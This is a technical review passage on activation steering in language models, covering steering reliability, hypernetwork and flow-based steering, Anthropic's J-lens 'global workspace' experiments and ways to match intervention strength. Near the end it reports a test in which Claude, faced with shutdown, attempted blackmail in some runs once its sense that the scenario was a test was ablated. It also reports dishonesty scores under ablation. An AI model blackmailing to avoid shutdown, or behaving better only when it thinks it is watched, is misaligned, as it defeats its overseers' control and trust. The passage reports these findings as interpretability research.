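Results were mixed for formatting habits, the fifth category. Steering reliably produced double spacing but often did worse than prompting at capital letters. Results varied even more between individual behaviours. Steering scored more than 60 points higher than prompting on hallucination (making up facts), but 40 to 60 points lower on Marie Curie and "doctor".

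Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but struggles to supply knowledge, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. But the same model scores 89.1 on public figures when prompted, so it has this knowledge, and steering with one vector at one layer fails to bring it out. A personality trait may need only a general shift in tone, whereas a convincing imitation of Curie requires different facts for different questions.

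The ranking of the categories is less certain than the table suggests. Stock characters and formatting habits peaked highest when Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, while personality traits peaked lower and faded sooner. The only finding common to both results is that steering worked poorly for public figures. The table also omits how much steering damaged the answers. Their average relevance to the question fell to 44.0, from around 80 with prompting, and their coherence fell to 49.3, from about 88. These drops would have sharply lowered a score based on AxBench's harmonic mean.

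In the cross-family audit by Wu, Zhao and Chen, concrete concepts such as animals steered more strongly than abstractions such as justice. This finding and Bas and Novak's seem to conflict, but both could hold because the audit compared concrete topics with abstract ones, whereas Bas and Novak compared ways of behaving with particular identities.

Bas and Novak tested whether the size of the difference between the positive and negative examples predicts how well a behaviour will steer. Across the 50 behaviours, its correlation with the average trait score was close to zero (−0.045). As they added more examples, the difference shrank while steering improved.

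### Vectors that push the wrong way

Averages can also hide failures within a single behaviour. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) built difference-in-means vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Both models are long out of date, but the study shaped much of the later work.

For each question, they took the model's score for the answer that matched the behaviour and subtracted its score for the other answer. They measured this difference at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, which slopes upwards if the vector works. On several question sets, the line sloped downwards for almost half the questions, meaning the vector made the intended answer less likely.

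The answer format accounted for some of this. Some vectors worked better when the matching answer was "A", others when it was "B" or "Yes", although Tan and colleagues had balanced the answers in the examples used to build the vectors. For some behaviours the typical slope was close to zero. The researchers suggested that the question sets might be poor, that the model might not represent these behaviours as directions, or that what looks like one behaviour to a person might be several to the model. Behaviours that steered well in one model tended to steer well in the other, so the cause probably isn't specific to either model. Adding instructions to the prompt usually weakened the vectors' effect, and they stayed most effective where the model's unsteered behaviour had changed least.

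Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause using 36 question sets of the same kind, again in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering moved about a third of all answers the wrong way, ranging from 3% on the best set to 50% on the worst.

Better prompts weren't the solution. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven prompt formats, with and without instructions, examples and a filled-in answer. The resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet none of the formats clearly steered better than the others. (Ye and colleagues found large differences between sources of activations, but they scored free-form answers.)

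Two properties of the activations did predict success. One is directional agreement. Each pair of examples gives its own difference vector, and steering worked better when these pointed the same way as their average. The other is how cleanly the positives and negatives separate along the concept vector:

d′ = (m₊ − m₋) / s,

where m₊ and m₋ are the average projections of the positive and negative examples and s is their spread.

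This need not contradict the null result for the 50 behaviours, because the raw gap between two averages doesn't show how much the examples overlap. Suppose the gap is 4 units for each of two behaviours. If the spread is 1 for the first behaviour, d′ is 4 and its examples hardly overlap. If the spread is 8 for the second, d′ is 0.5 and its examples mostly overlap. Bas and Novak describe their measure as a difference in activations in one place and as a difference in judged trait scores in another, but they don't divide by the spread in either. Their result is a reason to distrust the raw gap, but it doesn't test d′ on free-form answers.

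### No usable direction, or an expensive one?

Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when the model doesn't represent a behaviour as a coherent direction. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) think this diagnosis is usually wrong. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, which is about steering with a single vector, they argue that a useful vector often exists but researchers miss it because they test the wrong layer or strength.

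The study tested 20 concepts, from sycophancy to an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. For each concept, it combined five pairs of contrasting prompts with 100 questions to get 500 difference vectors at every layer, then averaged them. An optimiser then searched for the best layer and strength by trying 50 combinations. The model answered 100 new questions for each combination, which made 5,000 answers per search. A judge rated the answers from 0 to 100 for the concept and for coherence, and the average of these two ratings is the combination's utility.

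Some concepts steered well over a wide range of settings, and others only over a narrow range. The best layer also varied from concept to concept. So when a test fixes the layer, as Bas and Novak did with layer 15, a concept can fail even if its vector would work well a few layers away.

Robertson and colleagues also found a way to shorten the search. Before steering, they measured the difference vectors at the last token of the prompt and computed the average cosine similarity between all pairs of them at each layer. Layers with high average similarity tended to steer well. Limiting the search to the 15 layers with the highest averages reduced the trials needed to reach 95% of the best utility from 13.7 to 8.2 on average, and hardly changed the best utility. The shortcut did noticeable harm in 8 of the 60 model-concept combinations, with a loss of 10.8 points in the worst case.

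Utility is a lenient measure because a fluent answer with no trace of the concept scores (0 + 100) / 2 = 50, whereas it would score zero on AxBench. The optimiser also selected the settings using the same 100 questions that were used to calculate the reported score, which inflates the best result somewhat.

The search doesn't solve everything, and the most interesting part of the paper explains why. Robertson and colleagues define a concept's granularity as

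G = γ / A,

where γ is the average cosine similarity between difference vectors that come from the same question but different prompt pairs. If G is well above 1, the prompts agree on a direction for any one question, but that direction changes from question to question.

Suppose a concept has two questions with five prompt pairs for each, and the difference vectors are all (1, 0) for one question and all (0, 1) for the other. The vectors within each question agree perfectly, so γ = 1. Of the 45 pairs of vectors, 20 come from the same question and have a similarity of 1, and 25 come from different questions and have a similarity of 0. So A = 20/45 ≈ 0.44 and G = 2.25. The averaged vector is (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the right direction for either question, and changing the layer or strength of the intervention will not fix that.

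The actual values are much less extreme, ranging from 0.73 to 1.18 in Gemma-3-27B. Half the concepts fall below 1, so their difference vectors agree less between prompts on the same question than overall. A low value may therefore partly reflect the wording of the prompts, which stays the same from question to question. Even so, concepts with higher granularity tended to reach lower best utilities (a correlation of −0.46) and to take more trials to reach them (0.44). Each correlation accounts for about a fifth of the variation.

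Granularity also gives some support to the idea that behaviours are easier to steer than content. Ten of the 20 concepts are behaviours, such as hedging or moralising, and ten are content, such as cooking or economics. The six concepts with the highest granularity in Gemma-3-27B are all content. Average granularity is 1.03 for content and 0.90 for behaviours, although two content concepts, cryptography and the sea, have low values.

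The paper's appendices contain considerable evidence for the opposing view. For concepts with high granularity, the intervention still performed clearly worse than prompting, even after a long search. On average, the choice of question accounted for 42% of the variation in direction, and the particular combination of question and prompt for another 42%. Robertson and colleagues write that when the question's share is large, "no single vector can serve them all".

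So some failures occur because finding a good vector takes a lot of searching, and others because no single vector is enough. The claim that a good vector exists is hard to refute, since a failed search may just have been too short. The gap between ReFT-r1 and difference in means also suggests that a good single vector may exist but not be found by averaging, which a search over layers and strengths would miss.

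### Learning one model for every concept

If the right direction depends on the question, a natural remedy is to compute a new vector for each question. Not having to train a separate vector for every concept would also help. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) does both with a hypernetwork, a network whose output serves as a setting for another network.

HyperSteer's hypernetwork starts as a copy of the Gemma-2 model it will steer, with the later layers removed. It takes a description of a concept as input, such as an instruction to write in C++ syntax, and produces one vector, which Sun and colleagues add to the original model's activations at layer 20. Training leaves the original model unchanged and adjusts the hypernetwork so that its vectors make example answers containing the concept more likely. The training data has 72 examples for each of about 16,000 AxBench concepts.

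The simplest version takes only the concept's description as input, so it produces the same vector whatever the user asks. Another also takes the user's prompt. The strongest takes both, plus the model's activations on that prompt, which it receives through an attention module in each of its own layers.

Flow-based steering, which Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, introduced under the name FLAS, drops the single vector altogether. It moves the activation in several small steps and works out each step from where the last one ended:

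h_{k+1} = h_k + (T/N) · v(h_k, kT/N, c).

Here c is the concept's description, N is the number of steps (three by default) and T sets the overall strength. The function v is a small transformer block, with about 98 million parameters for Gemma-2-2B. It takes the current activations, the time and the description, and returns a direction for each token. If v always returned the same vector for a concept, the steps would add up to T times that vector, which is ordinary steering with α = T.

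Jin and colleagues also train on example answers that contain the concept. They vary T randomly during training so that the block works at different strengths, and they add a penalty when different concepts produce similar directions. At test time they set T to 2 for every concept.

The AxBench scores at layer 20 for concepts that were in the training data (with new instructions) and for concepts that weren't are:

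| System | 2B, seen | 2B, unseen | 9B, seen | 9B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, with the user's prompt | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, with the model's activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

On the larger model, the description-only version of HyperSteer scores 0.633 on unseen concepts, while ReFT-r1 scores 0.630 after training on examples of each concept it steers. A hypernetwork given only a description of a concept can therefore produce a vector about as good as one trained for that concept.

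Letting the vector depend on the prompt and the model's activations raises the score from 0.633 to 0.934. This fits the finding that directions rotate from question to question, but the gain could also come from the stronger version's extra attention modules and access to more information.

FLAS does better again, with a large lead over prompting on the smaller model. On the larger model it leads by only 0.022, which could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for its score on unseen concepts with the smaller model runs from 0.968 to 1.060, so an error of 0.022 would not be unusual. Jin and colleagues also tested FLAS on 100 unseen concepts they drew themselves, because the benchmark's list wasn't public, while the prompting and HyperSteer scores come from a different set of 500.

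FLAS works better with several steps than with one. In the smaller model, it scored 0.837 on unseen concepts with one step and 1.015 with three, and more than three brought no clear gain. When Jin and colleagues cut off access to the concept's description, the score fell to 0.109, so the system isn't succeeding through a general change that the judge would rate highly for any concept. With no change to the method, a version they trained for Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model, scored 0.960 on unseen concepts.

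Both systems improve with more training concepts. Sun and colleagues trained HyperSteer on between 10 and about 16,000 concepts, and each tenfold increase raised its score on unseen concepts by roughly the same amount. Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on sets of five sizes, from 9 to 16,000 concepts. It overtook prompting on the smaller model between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts and was still improving at 16,000. The extra concepts mainly raised the concept rating, while instruction following and fluency stayed about the same.

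Part of this improvement may come from overlap between the training and held-out concepts. AxBench's list contains near-duplicates, such as the two descriptions of programming errors mentioned earlier, and both systems hold out concepts from that list. An "unseen" concept may therefore closely resemble one in the training data, and this becomes more likely as the training set grows. Grouping similar descriptions and holding out whole groups would show how much of the improvement remains when the held-out concepts differ from the training concepts in more than wording.

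## Does the same concept vector work when the task changes?

AxBench uses the same task for every concept, so a vector can pass by making a few related words more likely. A test of cross-task generalisation would apply one vector to different questions about the same concept.

The most direct evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026. They ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

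### What a J-lens vector represents

A J-lens vector reflects an activation's average effect on what the model says, and the averaging matters if one vector is to work in many tasks. A nudge towards France may mainly raise the score for "Paris" when a prompt asks for a capital, and for "French" when it asks for a language. Averaging over many texts shrinks these effects, because they depend on the question, and leaves the general tendency to say "France". Gurnee and colleagues call such representations verbalizable, meaning the model could put them into words if the occasion arose.

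An older technique, the logit lens, applies the model's output matrix directly to a middle layer, as though every layer used the same coordinates. The J-lens corrects for how the coordinates change between layers. In all three Claude models tested, swaps along J-lens vectors changed the answer more often than swaps along logit-lens vectors.

The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has entries, so a sum of enough J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit each sum to a few vectors, usually no more than 25, and allow no negative coefficients. The J-space is the set of all such sums. Any activation splits into a J-space component, which is the nearest point in the J-space, and a remainder. In the toy example with France and China, h = (3, 0.8, 5) splits into (3, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 5). In Claude, the J-space component never accounted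 for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

The J-lens also works only at certain depths. On a scale from 0 (the first layer) to 100 (the last), its readouts are mostly noise before about 38 and largely match the next token after about 92.

### One swap, four questions

The main test consists of 192 swap trials and uses 16 prompt templates, four for each category of concept. For each pair of concepts, the experimenters applied the same swap to all four prompts, at every token position across a band of middle layers. A trial succeeded if the right answer for the new concept became the model's top prediction.

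The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials (40%). At double strength, which is no longer a true exchange, it succeeded in 101 (53%).

These totals combine very different results. At normal strength, the intervention succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. The other 34 successes came from 96 trials with months and animals, and the success rate was higher for months. With only 16 concepts tested, the overall rate is weak evidence of how well the intervention would work on a new concept.

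For countries, though, this is good evidence of cross-task generalisation. Only six trials failed, so even if all six involved the same question, the swap still worked for half of that question's 12 pairs. The vectors must therefore have worked on all four questions, which a vector that merely promoted the word "Beijing" could not have done. But the questions are all about simple facts, so the vectors may not work for more complicated uses of the concept.

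### Why number words failed

When a swap failed, the model usually gave the correct answer for the original concept, and the new concept's answer often appeared lower in its ranking. The failures were mainly among concepts that were only weakly present before the swap, as measured by cosine similarity.

Part of this relationship follows from the swap formula. Let c_s and c_t be the activation's coordinates for the source concept and the target. Exchanging them changes the activation by

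h' − h = (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s).

The size of the change therefore depends on how much of the source concept the activation already contains, however good the concept's vector is. If the coordinates are 2 for France and 0 for China, the swap adds 2(v_China − v_France). If they are 0.1 for "five" and 0 for "six", it adds only 0.1(v_six − v_five), which is about a twentieth as large if the vectors in each pair are similarly far apart.

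Some failures may have occurred only because the push was too small, which would explain why doubling it added 25 successes. Other possible explanations are that Claude handles small numbers outside the J-space or that the J-lens vector for "five" fits poorly. Using an equally large push for every concept would help to separate these explanations, because a small coordinate could no longer explain why a number word failed.

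### Swapping a concept that the prompt never mentions

In the country test, the word "France" is in the prompt, so the swap might work by overwriting the model's representation of that word. Gurnee and colleagues also used 50 two-step questions in which the concept appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, like the one about the animal that spins webs. In that example, swapping the spider vector for the ant vector changed the top answer from 8 to 6.

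For each question, the experimenters replaced the unspoken concept with one drawn at random from the same category. After the swap, the answer matching the new concept ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Similar swaps worked in individual examples of quite different tasks:

- Claude completed a couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" early in the line gave "morning light", so the swap changed a word that comes before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.
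- Asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Claude answered with the Chinese word for "big". Swapping the English vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".
- Told that its last choice had made it happy or sad, Claude had to pick A or B. Swapping vectors for words such as "repeat" and "switch" reversed its choice in both cases.

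The spider swap might have worked by partly exchanging the answers themselves, if the spider vector overlapped with the vector for "8" and the ant vector with the vector for "6". Gurnee and colleagues tested this by applying the swap over different ranges of layers and comparing it with a direct swap of the two answers. If the spider swap worked only through this overlap, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Swaps of the spider type took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%, before the model had computed the answer. This comparison covers only successful trials in Sonnet 4.5, and individual trials may differ from the median.

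To solve (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude computes 21, then 42, then 49. Replacing the vector for 42 with the vector for 63 made the model answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing the vector for 21 with the same vector made it answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The vector for 63 produced different answers because different steps remained, so it can't have contained either answer.

This also shows that swaps can work on some numbers. In the same sum, swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, and swapping the 7 had only a partial one. The swaps that worked replaced numbers the model had computed, while the weak ones replaced numbers in the prompt, which is also where the number words in the main test appear. One sum isn't enough to establish a rule, but the result fits the suggestion that Claude handles some numbers outside the J-space.

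Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) at Anthropic's request. He considers another possible explanation for the results on countries, in which the model has a general direction for "Frenchness". Adding a direction for "is a country" would give France, and adding one for "is a capital city" would give Paris. The model would then work out "Frenchness" and "capital" in parallel and add them together, rather than working out the country first and then its capital. Nanda thinks this is unlikely in Claude, because swapping France and swapping Paris should then be about equally effective at any given layer, and in the middle layers they weren't.

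Even if Nanda's alternative were right, the vector would still work across tasks, since "Chineseness" plus "language" would give "Chinese" just as "Chineseness" plus "capital" gives "Beijing". This mechanism would be simpler than step-by-step reasoning, and it might help explain why countries swap so well. But it would not extend easily to the arithmetic example, where the effect of 63 depends on a multiplication.

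### Which part of a concept vector has the effect?

These experiments show that J-lens vectors work, but other directions for the same concept might work equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues took concept vectors they had made by other methods, split each into its J-space component and the remainder, and swapped each part separately.

In one of these experiments, the naming task with the "Tell me about" vectors, the J-space components succeeded in 59% of trials, the remainders in 5%, and the J-lens vectors themselves in 88%.

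This is less surprising than it sounds, because the J-lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says. But a similar experiment gives some evidence that a J-lens vector makes a concept available to report, rather than simply forcing out the word. The experimenters told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and added a single J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", while it read the user's message. In most trials the model named the concept when asked what it had detected, but didn't say the word earlier in its answer.

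The two-step questions give a stricter test, because the model never has to say the concept. For each unspoken concept, the experimenters averaged activations over prompts that hinted at it in different ways and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. The J-space component of this vector held only about 10–15% of its variance. Over 90 questions, the swaps put the new answer first at these rates:

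| What the experimenters swapped | Success |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space components | 61% |
| Remainders | 28% |
| Remainders, with the J-space clamped | 6% |

Most of the remainder's effect passed through the J-space. The success rate fell from 28% to 6% when the experimenters clamped the concept's J-space coordinates, resetting them at every position and layer to their values from a run without any intervention. If the 28% had come from a second route from concept to answer that bypasses the J-space, clamping should not have lowered it. Later layers may instead copy the new concept from the remainder into the J-space, from which it then affects the answer. In the naming task, clamping reduced the success rate from 5% to zero.

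However, clamping keeps the original concept in the J-space while the remainder points to the new one, so the model receives conflicting information. The result shows that the J-space usually has more influence when the two conflict, but the remainder could still affect the model when they agree.

The model's weights may explain why a small part of the activation can serve so many tasks. Gurnee and colleagues fed individual directions into the next layer's MLP and measured the size of its output. In many of the model's middle layers, J-lens vectors produced outputs up to about ten times as large as random directions did. A small group of attention heads also copied J-lens vectors from one token position to another unusually accurately. Switching off these heads cut how often the model reported a planted concept from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads in the same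 layers did not reduce it.

### Uses of a concept that the swap leaves alone

The same vector does not work for every use of a concept. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude short passages in languages such as Spanish and swapped the vector for the passage's language with another. With Spanish swapped for French, the results for one passage were:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
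| Name an author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the first four kinds of answer changed to match the swap almost every time, while continuation and the detection of a foreign sentence hardly changed. The J-lens detected "Spanish" about equally in all these tasks, so the presence of "Spanish" alone doesn't show that the model is using it.

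*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) draws a parallel with the human brain. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. According to this theory, routine processing can happen without information being shared so widely. Similarly, a vector that changes everything Claude tells you about a passage's language may fail to make it write in another language.

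The experimenters applied this swap only to the question's tokens, so the model could still imitate the unaltered passage, which might help explain why it kept writing Spanish. A second experiment avoids this problem by intervening at every position. Claude read passages with lines of a fixed width, and the experimenters replaced every number in the forties with the matching number in the sixties. When asked for the length of a line, the model changed its answer from 46 to 65, and when asked for the first letter of that number, it changed from F to S. But when it continued the text, it broke the lines in the same place as before.

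This null result is weaker than it looks, because the J-lens showed no numbers while Claude was continuing the text. By the formula above, exchanging two coordinates that are both near zero changes almost nothing, so the swap could hardly have moved the line breaks. The line-width experiment does show that the model can use a number without putting it in the J-space. The language experiment provides the evidence that the model can leave a concept unused even when the J-lens shows it.

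Another comparison supports the idea that the model represents the same property in two ways. The experimenters showed Claude some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. This instruction raised "python" in the J-lens by several standard deviations. The experimenters also tested a separate concept vector for Python code, after removing the vector's J-space component. Real Python code activated this vector, but the instruction to imagine Python hardly did.

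A concept's role can also change from layer to layer, even within the J-space, so the layer at which a researcher intervenes can determine which uses of the concept change. In one experiment, Claude was given a sentence that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name either the country described or a different one. Ablating the "France" vector in later layers (75–92) made Claude less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Ablating it in earlier layers (38–54) had almost no effect on the first task, but made Claude about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country. An equally large change along another country's vector had a significantly smaller effect.

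### Removing many concepts at once

Gurnee and colleagues also ablated the J-space more broadly. At each token position, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors over a light, medium or heavy band of layers, sparing those for tokens the model was likely to say next. Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on the two-step questions from nearly perfect to almost zero, but disturbed the prediction of ordinary text much less. Across 14 tasks, it had little effect on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification or finding an answer in a passage. Performance on translation, summarising, analogies and writing sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. To check for general damage, they removed random directions over the medium band and measured accuracy on the two-step questions and agreement on ordinary text. For the 14 tasks, they compared the results with Haiku's instead,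 so the evidence of selective damage there comes mainly from the contrast between tasks. That contrast may also arise because most of the tasks that were little affected require only a choice or a copied phrase, whereas many of those that got worse require longer text, in which small errors can build up.

A narrower ablation changed how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved in a blackmail test. In the test, the model acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Without the ablation, the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test in 71% of runs, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. Ablating the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" reduced the 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

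Nanda is cautious about this result because removing these vectors may only stop the model from writing words like "fictional". The rest of its output may then change just because its reasoning no longer includes the statement that this is a test. He still expects some real effect, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of removing the concept from the effect of removing the words.

In a better-controlled ablation, Gurnee and colleagues used a Haiku 4.5 they had trained to write reflections on ethical principles when interrupted during a task. The training made its reports more honest even when nobody interrupted it, and its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 in a test about invented software bugs. Ablating 176 vectors for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the score back to 0.22. The same ablation left the original model at 0.25, so the increase on this test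 depended on the training. The result was less clear in a second test, on following hidden instructions to deceive. The ablation raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but also raised the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48.

### Attempts to replicate the results

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia replicated parts of the work using Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They computed the J-lens from 25 texts instead of a thousand, which Anthropic's tests suggest is enough. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on which item the model named, and swaps involving unspoken English words in multilingual questions worked well. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, though Nanda says his team may have made mistakes or Qwen may be less capable than Claude.

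The most awkward result came from the two-step questions, where swapping the unspoken concept seemed to have a weak effect. Swapping the answer worked about equally well on some questions, and over the whole set it "turned out to strictly dominate". Nanda suggests that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and used pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors may be closely related. The explanation he rejects for Claude may therefore be right for Qwen on these questions. He offered this interpretation after seeing the result, so it needs a test on harder questions. For now, the finding that the unspoken concept matters separately from the answer comes only from experiments on Claude.

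Nanda's list of replicated experiments also leaves out the 16-template test, the most direct test of whether one vector works across tasks. Running it in Qwen would be especially useful, because a France vector that worked only by containing "Paris" should fail on questions about language.

The team did find one new case in which the same vectors affected several tasks. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and the J-lens showed these tokens when the model read ambiguous sentences. Steering away from the tokens' vectors made the model less likely to recognise a pun, continue a rhyme or respond to a request for wordplay. The evidence is preliminary because the researchers used only two prompts per task and retuned the steering strength for every prompt and vector. Ablating the vectors instead had little effect.

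The post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a more negative result, but from a different test, which compared how well the J-lens and the logit lens predict the model's next token from its middle layers. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Both models date from 2019 and have at most 355 million parameters.

The experiment includes no swaps, so it doesn't directly test whether a vector for France works across questions. Its main result also agrees with Gurnee and colleagues, who found that the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting Claude's next token through most of the model. They don't consider this a flaw, because the J-lens is meant to show what information the model is using before it reaches an answer.

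The post's other result is harder to dismiss, because the J-lens also did worse than the logit lens at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, where its averaging over later outputs should have helped. The post notes that the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, which may explain some of the gap. But it is still unclear whether J-lens vectors are useful in small models at all. Swapping countries in GPT-2 would test this more directly.

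## How should the strength of interventions be compared?

The coefficient α in h' = h + αv does not by itself measure the strength of an intervention, because concept vectors differ in length. With α = 2, a concept vector of length 10 moves the activation by 20, while one of length 40 moves it by 80. Activations also differ in length between layers and between models, so the same shift can be large or small relative to the activation. A shift of 20 is 40% of the length of an activation of length 50, but only 5% for an activation of length 400.

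A concept can seem hard to steer only because its vector is short. Similarly, in specificity tests, a random vector is a fair comparison only if it disturbs the model about as much as the concept vector does.

### Length, and length relative to the activation

The simplest correction is norm matching, which rescales every vector to the same length (its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this within a layer for the vectors of seven behaviours. The same α then moves the activations the same distance for every behaviour at that layer, but not across layers or models.

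To compare layers and models, researchers can set the push as a fraction of the activation's length:

h' = h + c‖h‖v̂,

where ‖h‖ is the length of the activation, v̂ is the concept vector scaled to length one, and c is the fraction. With c = 0.2, the push is always a fifth as long as the activation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses this scale because a fixed coefficient could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another.

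That paper uses the length of each token's activation, whereas Raj divides by the average length at the layer. These lengths can differ considerably. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measured activations in seven models and found that their lengths were fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen but varied widely in Gemma.

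The original length of a difference-in-means vector is informative, because setting α = 1 adds a difference of the size that the model itself produces. In the model steered in *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), activations at the chosen layers averaged about 244 to 391 in length, while the vectors were 33 to 59 long, so setting c = 1 would have pushed the model about seven times as far as any contrast in the data.

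### Matching the change in the output

Two pushes of equal length can still disturb a model by very different amounts, because some directions affect its output much more than others. KL matching deals with this by measuring the change in the output itself. If p_i is the probability of token i before steering and q_i its probability afterwards, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i).

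The divergence is zero when steering changes nothing, and it grows as steering lowers the probability of tokens that were likely without it. If two tokens start at 50% each and steering makes them 71% and 29%, the divergence is about 0.1.

In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) used roughly this value as a budget when comparing concept vectors with null directions. They steered the model on neutral prompts unrelated to the behaviour, averaged the divergence to get κ, and adjusted each vector's coefficient until κ was between 0.09 and 0.11. The search never used the behaviour scores, so it couldn't favour coefficients that produced the desired behaviour.

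For small pushes, κ follows a simple formula. Suppose steering changes the score of token i by δ_i. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so

q_i = p_i exp(δ_i) / Σ p_j exp(δ_j).

Substituting this into the definition gives

KL = log(Σ p_i exp(δ_i)) − Σ p_i δ_i.

When the changes are small, the first term is approximately the mean of δ plus half its variance, with each token weighted by its probability. The second term subtracts the mean, which leaves

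KL ≈ ½ Var(δ).

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that raising every token's score by the same amount counts as zero change by this measure, because the increase has no variance and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The remaining step connects δ to the concept vector. For a small push cv, the score changes are approximately δ = cBv, where the matrix B records how much each token's score responds to each entry of the activation. Their variance is c²vᵀBᵀCBv, where C = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the matrix that computes a variance under the probabilities p. Averaging BᵀCB over the neutral prompts gives a matrix F, and therefore

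κ ≈ ½c²vᵀFv.

The Fisher information matrix F describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to small moves in every direction, and vᵀFv is the sensitivity along v. Doubling the coefficient quadruples the divergence. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a full derivation for middle layers.

If two unit vectors have vᵀFv equal to 4 and 1, they reach κ = 0.1 at c = √(0.2/4) ≈ 0.22 and c = √(0.2/1) ≈ 0.45 respectively. At equal lengths, the first would produce four times the divergence, so if it also had the larger effect on behaviour, that could be because it carried the concept or just because it disturbed the model more.

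Differences in real models are much larger. Wang and colleagues calculated how many directions the output is effectively sensitive to. In GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 entries, the median was 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries, an approximate method gave medians between 3 and 6. A random vector of equal length is therefore a weak comparison, because it lies mostly along directions that hardly affect the output.

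The formula fails for large pushes. If two tokens start at 50% each and steering changes their scores by +4.5 and −4.5, the formula gives a divergence of about 10, but the true value is 3.8. Luo and colleagues avoid this error by measuring κ directly.

KL matching also depends on the prompts. Luo and colleagues measured the divergence over 16 tokens on a set of neutral prompts. Raj used only the next token, on 48 prompts from the six behaviours that were not being steered, and accepted differences of up to 10%. Two vectors that match on one of these measures may not match on the other, or on the questions used to test the behaviour.

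Wang and colleagues compared steering methods at equal effect. They steered models towards verb forms, such as "runs" instead of "run", until each method gave the intended form the same probability, then measured how much the probabilities of unrelated tokens had changed. In GPT-2 Small, the changes were typically 1.4 times as large with difference-in-means steering, and 6.5 times as large with activation addition, as with a method that used the Fisher matrix to choose its direction. This comparison is useful for choosing a method, but it excludes cases in which a method never reaches the target probability.

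### Changing an activation's direction or its length

Steering usually changes both the direction and length of an activation. Suppose an activation is h = (3, 4) and the concept vector points along the first entry. The activation has length 5, and its cosine similarity with the concept vector is 3/5 = 0.6. Adding 3 along the concept vector gives (6, 4), with a length of 7.2 and a cosine similarity of 0.83. Rescaling the result to length 5 gives about (4.2, 2.8). This keeps the direction of (6, 4), but the second entry, which is unrelated to the concept, has fallen from 4 to 2.8.

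Aparin and Gaintseva separated the two changes by writing the steered activation as

h' = β‖h‖(γs + √(1 − γ²) u),

where s is the concept's unit vector and u is the direction of the rest of the activation. The number γ sets the cosine with the concept, and β multiplies the original length.

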